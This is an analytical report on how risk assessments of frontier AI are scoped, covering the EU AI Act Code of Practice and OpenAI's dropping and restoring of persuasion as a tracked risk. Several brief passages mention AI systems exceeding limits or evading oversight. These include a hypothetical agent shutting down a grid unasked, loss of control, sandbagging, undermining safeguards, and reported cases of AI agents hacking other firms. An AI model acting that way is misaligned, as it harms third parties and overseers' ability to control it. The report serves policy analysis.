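# Scoping of risk assessments for frontier AI systems: who identifies significant issues and what is excluded

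## What scoping is and why it decides what an assessment can find

Scoping is the early step of a risk assessment in which people decide which issues to examine and which to leave out. This report covers assessments of frontier AI systems, which are general-purpose AI models, or products built on them, that are among the most capable of their time. The possible dangers of such a system range from help with biological weapons to bad medical advice, and no team can study them all. Lawmakers decide part of the list, and the developer, the company that builds the model, usually decides much of the rest.

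The term got its formal definition in US environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they take major actions with significant effects. By 1977 these statements had grown so long that many witnesses at public hearings complained that it was hard to tell the important from the trivial. The Council on Environmental Quality's *National Environmental Policy Act—Regulations* (1978) introduced scoping as a remedy, defining it as "an early and open process" for settling which issues a statement would address and identifying the significant ones. The main change was that the process was to be open. In *Scoping Guidance*, the council's general counsel, Yost (1981), wrote that agencies had always planned what to cover and in what detail, but had too often finished that planning "outside of public view".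 The definition is still useful, although the council has since removed every version of the rules from the federal code in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, a final rule of January 2026.

Companies more often start from ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for managing risk. The current edition (ISO, 2018) puts a step named "scope, context and criteria" before any search for risks, and lists "specific inclusions and exclusions" among the things to consider in that step. People later use the criteria to judge whether a risk is significant. ISO is preparing a third edition.

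The environmental rules and the standard give outsiders different roles in scoping. The 1978 rules required an agency to invite other interested people to take part, including likely opponents of the project. Under ISO 31000, the organisation sets the scope itself and fits the criteria to its own values, objectives and resources, taking stakeholders' views into account. The earlier edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2009), describes consultation as "an input to decision making, not joint decision making". It also defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are the organisation's own. These may well include the safety of outsiders, but only if the organisation chooses to include it.

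### The order of the steps

The fullest account of how these ideas fit frontier AI comes from Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a literature review led from the University of Oxford. They follow ISO's sequence but take much of their content from a safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Their sequence has five steps:

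1. Planning sets the scope, the context and the criteria.
2. Identification produces a list of risks, with their sources, the events that might set them off and the likely consequences.
3. Analysis estimates how probable and how severe each risk on the list is.
4. Evaluation compares those estimates with the criteria.
5. Mitigation reduces the risks that fail the comparison.

Each step uses the output of the one before it. Suppose four employees at a company meet to plan the risk assessment for a new chat assistant. They agree to assess whether the model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. One of them also raises the risk that people in a mental-health crisis might rely on the assistant for months instead of seeing a doctor. Nobody in the room has a test for that and the launch is six weeks away, so they leave it out of the assessment.

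During identification, the staff write threat models, which are descriptions of how a model could lead to a particular harm, for the weapon and the break-in. Testers then write questions on virology and network security. During evaluation, the staff compare the two scores with their thresholds and find that both are below. Engineers add filters for the two topics anyway. The company's report concludes that the risks are acceptable, and every number in it is correct. But the company has no score, threshold or filter for the third danger, dependence. A reader cannot tell whether the staff looked into it and found little, or never looked.

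A risk missing from the scope can still be added later, since ISO describes the whole process as iterative and expects people to review the criteria as they go. But the evidence for it has to come from outside the tests, because no test was aimed at it. Complaints and incident reports are an obvious but incomplete source. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may include the events that drew the most public attention and miss more probable or more severe ones. ISO's definitions allow for this gap by stating that residual risk, the risk left after treatment, "can contain unidentified risk". As a modest safeguard, the 2018 edition says that analysts should document their exclusions and tell the decision makers about them.

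### Five kinds of exclusion

The chat assistant's scope left out a type of harm. This kind of exclusion is the easiest to notice, and it sometimes results from the choice of measuring tool. Developers mostly express their criteria as capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds suit questions like "can the model design a pathogen?" Ziosi and colleagues argue that they are poorly suited to harms that a model's performance does not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

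Two assessments can cover the same harm but consider different causes. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) separates misuse, where people intend the harm, from accidents, where they do not, and from structural risks, which grow out of economic and political forces such as competition between developers. It counts a model that pursues goals nobody meant it to have among the accidents. This cause should have its own category because it requires such different tests. A test showing that a model will not explain to a stranger how to shut down a power grid provides very little evidence about whether the same model, working as an agent with access to the grid's software, would shut it down unasked.

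A scope can also leave out a stage in a model's life. Developers train a model, often use it internally, and then release it, after which other firms modify it and build it into products. An assessment timed for release misses the internal use before it. In a survey of 51 experts that Koessler and Schuett cite, 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment and 94% that they should also do so before training, so few of these experts would defend release as the only checkpoint. Use after release is harder to cover because many harms appear only once other firms have put the model into applications at scale.

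Scoping can also leave out groups of people, most easily those who never use the product. For self-driving cars, one standard from the engineering association IEEE lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates alongside drivers and passengers. A comparable list for a chatbot would have to include people whom users harass with its help and speakers of languages nobody tested it in.

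Finally, a scope may leave out harms below a certain size. Koessler and Schuett cover only catastrophic risk, which they loosely define as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. An accident that killed ten thousand people might well fall outside that scope. They acknowledge that catastrophic risks may be entangled with smaller ones, so studying the catastrophic ones alone would give an incomplete picture.

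The limit can also be relative. Many developers look at marginal risk, the increase over some baseline such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If a developer disregards any increase of less than 10% over its last release, ten releases that each raise the probability of some harm by 9% would multiply it by about 2.4 (1.09 to the tenth power) without any of them exceeding the limit. Ziosi and colleagues report this worry as the "boiling frog".

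Several of these exclusions can fit in a short scope statement. For example, a scope of "catastrophic misuse of the released model" excludes smaller harms, accidents, the model's own conduct and everything that happens before release.

### Why general-purpose models are hard to scope

Established safety practice begins with the intended use of a product. In a hazard and operability study, a classical technique, engineers take each parameter of a system, such as the flow through a pipe, and apply guidewords to it: no flow, more flow, less flow. For every deviation from the design, they ask what could cause it and what would follow. This works because the pipe has a design flow. A general-purpose model has no single intended use from which to measure deviations, and people use it for tasks as different as tax returns, homework and software.

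The usual answer is to add unintended uses and foreseeable misuse to the scope. In their review, Ziosi and colleagues find that the methods for doing this are immature and judge that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Published lists of AI risks help, but the review cites a warning from Koessler and Schuett that a list without empirical data may give a false sense of completeness.

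The boundary of a frontier AI system is also unclear. A pharmaceutical company knows roughly where its product ends, but one firm may train a frontier model and sell the service, a second may retrain it for a new industry, and a third may connect it to a hospital's records. No standard method exists for listing these dependencies or for deciding who is responsible for each connection, and Ziosi and colleagues expect blind spots at those points.

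Developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training, and some abilities surprise them. The results also depend on how testers prompt the model, which tools they give it and how much computing time they allow per question. A tester who allows five attempts may miss an ability that shows up on the fiftieth, or one that appears when a customer supplies better tools. A team that leaves a danger out of scope because the model seems incapable of it is therefore relying on a finding that may not hold when the model is tested or used differently.

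Judging significance is harder for similar reasons. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Both standards refer directly to harm, whereas a capability threshold refers to a model's performance. It doesn't specify how often the ability would lead to injury, which depends on who wants to use it and what obstacles they face.

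The developer holds most of the evidence on these points, including the training data, unreleased test results and records of use, so the people who set the scope are largely the ones best placed to see what it omits. Outsiders who think an issue belongs in scope must often argue from public incidents and from what they can get the finished product to do.

### How wide a scope should be

There are good reasons to keep the scope narrow. The environmental statements of the 1970s covered so much that readers could not find what mattered. *Risk Identification*, a textbook chapter, says that a risk must be identified before anyone can manage it, but that trying to identify as many risks as possible can be a mistake, because the skill lies in choosing the right ones at a level of detail that suits analysis. Specialists' time is also limited, and a month spent on a remote danger leaves less time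 for likely ones. A narrow scope also allows claims that someone else can check, such as "The model scored below the threshold on this set of virology questions", unlike "The model is good for society". Researchers still disagree about how to turn harms such as discrimination into quantities that risk managers can use.

But a narrow scope leaves the public to discover the harms that nobody examined. The argument from measurement also has a weakness, because how easily a harm can be measured is not a reliable guide to how bad it is. The invented company dropped dependence from its list because it had no test for it, which reflects the testers' limits rather than the severity of the harm.

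Developers also have a conflict of interest. One that finds a serious risk may have to delay a product or pay for safeguards, and it can avoid finding the risk by leaving it out of scope. This can influence the choice of scope even when everyone acts in good faith. Law can create the same incentive. Where duties depend on a system's category, companies have reason to argue for a category with lighter duties. Ziosi and colleagues raise this danger about schemes that classify AI by risk level or sector.

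An assessment can account for an issue without studying it in depth, and recognizing this settles much of the dispute. The arguments about depth and staff time justify limiting full study to a short list of issues, but they don't justify leaving out the rest without explanation, since a sentence of explanation takes little time to write. The 1978 rules let an agency drop an issue from detailed study if it briefly explained why the effect would not be significant or pointed to an earlier review that covered it. The remaining dispute is over whether the stated reason is good and who gets to challenge it.

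### Four questions to ask of any scope

A list of issues drawn up by the developer's own staff may be excellent, but it reflects what they know and what they stand to lose. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many frameworks urge developers to involve affected people, but that the methods for doing so remain limited or underused. Affected people also have less influence when they are asked to comment on a finished list than when they take part while it can still change.

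Participants may judge significance by a number of deaths, a level of capability, an increase over an older model, or simply their own opinion. Each test includes different risks, and outsiders cannot reapply a test that nobody wrote down.

Readers need to know why each issue was excluded so that they can dispute the reason. "Too unlikely", "too small", "another body covers it" and "we cannot measure it yet" are different claims, and different evidence would refute them. Ziosi and colleagues, for example, leave monitoring and reporting out of their own paper and say that they did so to keep the scope manageable, which a reader can disagree with.

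The environmental rules required agencies to revise a scope when the project changed substantially or significant new information came in. Yost told agencies that a new issue may surface late, however thorough the scoping was, and that they must still assess it if it is significant.

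## How the EU Code of Practice chooses the risks to be assessed

Developers who offer the most capable AI models in the European Union can follow a written procedure to scope their risk assessments. Article 55 of the AI Act, an EU law that entered into force in August 2024, requires them to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level". Lawmakers defined "systemic risk" but left the list of risks to a code of practice. In July 2025, independent experts appointed by the European Commission finished the part of the code on severe risks, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues.

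Signing the Code is voluntary, and a developer may comply with the Act in some other way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). In practice, the Code is the default route, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Signing does not prove compliance, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can still find that a signatory has broken the Act.

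### The legal definition

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the firms that build on the model and then to their customers.

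High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the definition changes as those models improve. On a literal reading, a risk could even fall outside the definition once ordinary models can cause the same harm. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

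### From candidates to systemic risks

Measure 2.1 of the safety chapter turns the definition into a procedure with four steps:

1. The developer lists risks that its model could cause and that could be systemic, starting from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. It analyses the nature and the sources of each candidate.
3. It decides from that analysis which candidates are systemic risks.
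4. It adds four specified systemic risks, whatever the earlier steps produced.

In the first step, signatories list a broad range of possible risks. Samwald and colleagues give examples that signatories "will draw upon" for this list, including major accidents, critical infrastructure, public mental health, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, democratic processes, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The developer must also consider past incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and any relevant information that the AI Office or its Scientific Panel of Independent Experts has published or given it. The invented company that ignored users' dependence on its chat assistant would have had trouble doing so under the Code, because dependence belongs under public mental health and the lack of a test for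 it does not justify leaving it off the list.

For the analysis of a risk's nature, Appendix 1.2 names three essential characteristics, which repeat the three conditions of the legal definition. It then adds six contributing ones:

- The risk grows with a model's capabilities or emerges at the frontier.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond.
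- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- Its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The appendix gives no weights and no minimum number of contributing characteristics, so two careful teams could disagree about the same risk. Another appendix lists possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (a model's behavioural tendencies) and 13 circumstances, such as the tools a model can use and how many people use it.

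The fourth step involves no such judgement. Every signatory has to assess the following risks:

- **CBRN:** a model helps to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort what large populations or powerful decision makers believe or do.

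A signatory that has removed persuasion from its own safety framework, as OpenAI did in 2025, still has to assess manipulation under the Code.

Each risk on the final list requires much more work. The developer writes scenarios, gathers background information, runs state-of-the-art tests, estimates probability and severity, sets criteria for what is acceptable and monitors the model after release. It usually also has to bring in independent external evaluators. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The developer may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. A developer that adds a fifth risk therefore takes on considerable expense and another possible obstacle to release, while one that drops a candidate spends almost nothing. The Code is more lenient about added risks in one respect. A developer has to define measurable levels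 of capability for the four specified risks, but it may use different criteria for others if such levels do not suit the harm.

### Large-scale discrimination as an example

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that recruitment firms will use to sort job applications. Discrimination goes on the list of possible risks because non-discrimination is among the examples that signatories must draw upon. Another reason to keep it is that the analysis of risk sources includes "discriminatory bias" among the propensities. Discrimination has only some of the contributing characteristics, since the harm clearly grows with the model's reach but builds up slowly and does not depend on a few malicious people.

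Discrimination in hiring easily meets two of the three essential characteristics, because hiring decisions affect the EU market and a bias in one model can pass into every product that other firms build on it. The developer can still exclude the risk under the third, which requires it to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Its staff may argue that older and weaker models discriminate too, as did the simple screening software that employers used before them. If that argument prevails, the assessment of discrimination ends before anyone has written a scenario or run a test.

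One could argue that the scale of the harm does depend on high-impact capabilities, because employers would not hand over whole hiring decisions if the newest models were not good enough to read a CV and conduct an interview. Neither the Act nor the Code defines "specific to", so the developer decides whether this argument is right, at least until the AI Office disagrees.

### What the AI Office learns about exclusions

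The developer may not have to tell anyone why it excluded the risk of discrimination. Commitment 7 requires signatories to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market, with a short extension in some cases. Under Measure 7.3, the report must describe how the developer identified risks of the five types, and describe and justify the systemic risks it found. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed argument that those risks are acceptable. Neither measure expressly requires the developer to explain why it excluded a risk.

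The AI Office has two ways to find out why a developer dropped a candidate risk. The contents listed in Measure 7.3 are a minimum, and the report must include any information relevant to understanding the results of risk identification, which arguably covers the reason for dropping a candidate that the Code itself mentions. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must also keep a record of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and provide it on request, but an official has to suspect that something is missing and ask for it. The public sees less, because developers publish only a summary, and only where assessing or reducing systemic risk requires it. The US environmental rules of 1978 were stricter on this point, since an agency that dropped an issue from detailed study had to explain briefly why.

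A wrong exclusion can still come to light later. The developer has to repeat the full process if a serious incident, a new use or a change in the model materially undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable. It also has to tell the AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model led to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, even if it had not treated such breaches as a systemic risk. This safeguard is weaker than it looks for discrimination, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and cannot easily tell bias from bad luck. Someone has to compare thousands of decisions to find the pattern, and the developer skipped that kind of test when it excluded the risk.

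### Relief for "similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 lets a signatory do less work on a model that resembles an earlier one. For each risk, the signatory compares the model with a "safe reference model". This can be a model that was on the market before the chapter came out, or a newer one that has completed the full process with acceptable results and whose report the AI Office has received. In both cases, the signatory must know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

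The new model must then meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way the harm could occur. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, although the developer may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk. The two models must also have no known differences in design, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

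If the model passes, the developer does not have to commission external evaluations for that risk or give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model passes for every identified risk, the developer is also exempt from the six-monthly Model Report updates otherwise required for the most capable models.

This relief does not extend to risk identification, so the developer must still complete the four steps of Measure 2.1 before making the comparison. But because any model from before July 2025 may serve as the reference, the comparison can rest on a model that nobody assessed under the Code. If developers ignored a risk at the time, showing that the new model is no worse than the old one provides little reassurance. The rule for newer reference models is better because it requires them to have completed the full process, which makes it harder for a developer to accumulate many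 small increases in risk by calling each one negligible.

### How the list changed between drafts

The list of compulsory risks was longer at first. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates the first draft to 14 November 2024. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), signatories had to treat six risks as systemic:

- cyber offence
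- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- the automated use of models for AI research and development
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

The draft also required developers to look for new risks through exploratory testing, but it let them decide whether to treat any risks not on its list as systemic (they "may identify further systemic risks"). The chairs published this list while still asking readers, in the same draft, which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic.

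The test came a month later, in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final appendix keeps most of its criteria but drops three: whether major international reports recognised the risk, whether a developer could meaningfully assess it, and whether existing work had shown that at least parts of it could be assessed. The last two favour risks that already have tests. That is understandable in a document that tells companies what to test, but it makes a risk's significance depend partly on how well it can already be measured.

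The second draft had two tiers. The upper tier contained five "selected" risks, because the drafters had merged automated AI research into a broader category, loss of human oversight. "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" was still one of the five, with a note that it did not cover intentional misuse, although some later accounts say discrimination was demoted in this draft. The lower tier held privacy infringements, surveillance, child sexual abuse material, major accidents and other risks "for consideration". It is unclear whether signatories had to consider these risks, since they commit to doing so in one passage but are only "invited to draw from" them in another.

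The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination from the compulsory risks to the optional ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, criticised the drafters in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) for putting risks to fundamental rights in an optional category.

The final text of July 2025 is a compromise between the second and third drafts, though closer to the third. The second draft required developers to assess discrimination in every case, and the third moved it to an optional list. The final text does not return discrimination to the compulsory risks, but it replaces the optional list with the present procedure, in which a developer must put such risks through the analysis before it can drop them.

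The definitions also changed, though this is easier to miss. In the first draft, manipulation included loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". These effects could arise without anyone intending them, simply because hundreds of millions of people ask the same few models the same questions. The final definition covers the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, so a developer can assess harmful manipulation thoroughly without considering these unintended effects. Automated AI research no longer has a separate heading, but it remains among the sources of risk, and the final definition of loss of control mentions models that autonomously create or improve other AI systems.

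### Who took part

The AI Office selected 13 chairs and vice-chairs to draft the Code, and nine of them wrote the safety chapter. It chose the 13 for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests, and for gender and geographic diversity. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment. One of its vice-chairs, Marta Ziosi, is also first author on *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for pioneering work on neural networks, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

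Many others could comment. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew 354. The chairs wrote of "hundreds of participants" from industry, academia and civil society, while the web page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* gives the number as over 1,000. Participants had little time, since comments on the first draft closed after two weeks and those on the second were due by 15 January, soon after the holidays.

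The chairs held separate workshops for developers during the drafting. When the third draft came out, the European Commission promised dedicated workshops to developers and to representatives of member states, while the chairs only planned to invite civil society groups and firms that build on the models to additional workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that monitor lobbying, argued in a 2025 study that the process gave developers privileged access.

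The Commission's own announcement confirms that access was unequal, but the effect on the list is much harder to establish. The chairs explained many of their changes in the second draft, though they attributed suggestions only to "some respondents". An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the chairs removed discrimination from the compulsory list because developers asked them to or because their own reading of the Act changed. There was a decent reason to meet developers separately, since they know best which tests are feasible. But they also pay to assess each additional risk, so their advice on the list's length deserves some suspicion.

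### The dispute over the shorter list

The drafters' main argument was legal. Article 55 of the Act obliges developers to assess systemic risks, which must be specific to high-impact capabilities. If a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one, discrimination is a problem with AI in general, and that duty does not cover it. In the third draft, they added that the risks they had made optional were, as CDT quotes them, "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the EU's data-protection and platform laws.

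CDT disputed both points. It argued that existing digital rules do not address the risks to fundamental rights from general-purpose models. It also cited research in which larger language models understood African American English better but showed more covert prejudice against its speakers. The research covered only one kind of bias and did not test real hiring decisions. But if some forms of discrimination get worse as models improve, the drafters' legal argument does not rule them out.

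The drafters' argument about other laws is now somewhat weaker, because those laws currently cover less than the drafters expected. The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover recruitment software, were due to apply from August 2026. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027. Data-protection law still applies in the meantime, and the Commission has used the platform law to investigate sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

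Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected on constitutional grounds. They wrote to the Commission in March 2025 that a code of practice should not narrow a text that Parliament and the member states had agreed on. Their letter is some evidence of what the negotiators intended, but courts interpret the words of a law and are not bound by such letters. The Act's text mentions fundamental rights, but it also contains the condition about high-impact capabilities, which the negotiators accepted.

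Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, complained that the list copied the priorities of large developers. The second draft partly supports this, because one of its criteria was whether developers or researchers had already shown that they could assess the risk, and large developers had spent years building tests for weapons and hacking. But the drafters also consulted reports by the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

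Companies and some lawyers, by contrast, complained that the drafts went beyond the Act, and Meta gave this as a reason for refusing to sign the final version. The complaint has some merit for the first step, which covers topics the legal definition doesn't mention, such as non-human welfare. But a developer only has to consider such topics, and may drop any that don't meet the definition. In a note in the European Commission's second draft, the AI Office wrote that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for all developers, including those that do not sign, and that parts of the list might fit better in official guidelines.

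Most of these disagreements would be easier to settle if "specific to" had a fixed meaning. If it means that only the most advanced models can cause the harm, discrimination falls outside the definition, but cyber offence and manipulation probably do too, because people managed both with weaker tools or none. The drafters avoided this result by describing those risks in terms of an increase, such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". If a significant increase is enough for cyberattacks, it is hard to see why it should not be enough for discrimination. Somebody would then have to test whether the most advanced models make discrimination significantly worse, whereas a developer can currently conclude that they do not without testing.

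### Signatories and enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the Code, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, so it has to show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The AI Office can now demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, require corrective measures and restrict a model's availability in the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Commission said when these powers took effect that developers of the most advanced models must address the four specified risks and "threats to fundamental rights".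 A press statement does not change the Code, but a developer that drops every threat to fundamental rights at the third step will probably face questions.

So far, the Commission's known questions have mostly concerned matters other than how developers choose which risks to assess. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) and *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) date them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, adds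 that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. That article requires developers to assess systemic risks, so these questions may well have covered how they choose those risks, but neither Mondaq nor Mätzler mentions this.

In October the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave developers detailed advice on Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company oversees, manages and checks its handling of systemic risk. The advice affects scoping only indirectly. A developer that follows it will have a senior person who monitors risk assessment and does not also run research or product development, and who therefore has less to lose by adding a risk to the list of those to be assessed.

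The same month, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms. Hacking and loss of control are both specified risks, so these cases do not involve an excluded topic. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to them, partly because it is unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models.

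The AI Office also has limited capacity to challenge developers' lists. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Office does get help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and the Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Firms that build on a model have a legal right to complain about its developer, and they may be the first to notice a harm that the developer left out. The AI Office could also publish what it knows about large-scale discrimination or any other neglected risk. Every signatory would then have to consider that information the next time it drew up its list of candidate risks, though it could still decide at the third step that the risk was not systemic.

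## OpenAI's removal and return of persuasion as an assessed risk

Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must assess. OpenAI began assessing it in 2023 under the name "persuasion", dropped it in April 2025 and resumed assessing it in May 2026. The company published a document each time, so outsiders can check its reasons against its own rules.

### Persuasion in the first framework

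OpenAI (2023) set out the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It was a safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on which severe risks it assesses and what it does when a model reaches a set level of danger. It covered cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy, which is a model's ability to act and keep itself running without people. OpenAI graded each risk from low to critical.

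OpenAI graded a model's persuasiveness by comparing it with human persuaders. A model rated low was about as convincing as a poor article, and one rated medium matched an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a chat with a typical stranger. A model rated high had the influence of a "country-wide change agent", presumably someone who can sway a whole nation's politics. A model rated critical could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model can produce any content it is capable of at almost no cost.

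OpenAI committed to releasing only models that it rated medium risk or lower once safeguards were in place, so a high rating for persuasion would have blocked a release. On paper, this rule applied equally to a model that could swing a national election and one that could teach a biology student to make a weapon.

OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and its list of risk categories "almost certainly not exhaustive". Its Preparedness team had to watch for "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had listed yet, and argue for their inclusion. The team was to report monthly to the leadership, the board and an internal Safety Advisory Group. Any team that wanted to change the framework had to summarise the evidence for and against the change.

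### The criteria of 2025

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), appeared in April 2025 without persuasion. The search for unknown categories also became looser. OpenAI now makes a "holistic risk assessment" and reviews its categories periodically or when it learns significant new information. It tracks a category if the risk meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI enables severe harm in that area.
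2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for the severe harm.
3. **Severe:** a plausible threat model in that area would create severe harm.
4. **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, with the tools of about 2021 and without frontier AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

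OpenAI counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It set this high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety work covers lesser harms. It judged that three capability areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

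OpenAI also created a second list, of "research categories". These are capabilities that fail the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. For each one, the company promised to develop threat models and tests, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The list has five entries:

- long-range autonomy
- sandbagging, where a model underperforms in tests
- autonomous replication and adaptation
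- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

OpenAI moved nuclear capabilities there partly because nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting.

Persuasion appears on neither list. OpenAI dropped the risk that a model changes what the public believes, but kept other parts of the old category. In 2023, that category included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). Deception is now covered under "undermining safeguards" and social engineering under "long-range autonomy".

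### OpenAI's reason for the removal

OpenAI explained the removal in one paragraph. It said that the framework covers risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The company also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its work with C2PA, a coalition that develops labels showing where digital content came from, and its support for bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

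The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said the company would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed the same day, adds that the company trained ChatGPT to refuse requests for targeted political persuasion and forbade tools that impersonate candidates or local governments.

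These measures are substantive, and the ban on campaigning is stricter than anything a capability threshold would have required. But banning a use does not measure how persuasive the model is, which OpenAI had to do before release under the old framework.

### An influence campaign put through the criteria

The explanation does not go through the criteria one by one, so a hypothetical case is a useful test of them. Suppose twelve people want to swing a close national election. They use a model to run thousands of fake accounts, which hold a fifteen-minute conversation with each of five million undecided voters. The conversations change enough votes for their candidate to win narrowly.

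The campaign is plausible, since OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a highly persuasive model could dramatically affect elections. It is also net new, at least for these twelve activists, because that criterion explicitly considers the actor and the cost. Five million fifteen-minute conversations take 1.25 million hours, or about 625 people working full time for a year. The activists could not have hired that many people in 2021, although a government could have.

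The harm from persuasion is hard to measure directly. Testers can have volunteers talk to the model, record how far their opinions move and compare the result with that of human persuaders. They can't easily learn whether the same people would vote differently three weeks later, or whether a social network would have removed the accounts spreading the model's messages first. OpenAI's biological tests are also indirect, since they check whether a model can help troubleshoot laboratory work and nobody goes on to build the weapon. The link between test results and harm is probably weaker for persuasion, but this is a difference of degree.

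The fifth criterion may or may not be met. A court might annul the election if investigators find the campaign in time, but once the new government has taken office, nobody can undo several years of its decisions.

The campaign does not meet the severity criterion, because nobody dies and a changed election result is not economic damage. The new government might start a war, or might shrink a $3 trillion economy by a tenth, which would cost $300 billion. That harm would depend on politicians' later decisions, so OpenAI could reasonably call it too remote. However, OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement because faster progress "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", and that harm is no more direct than harm caused by a bad government.

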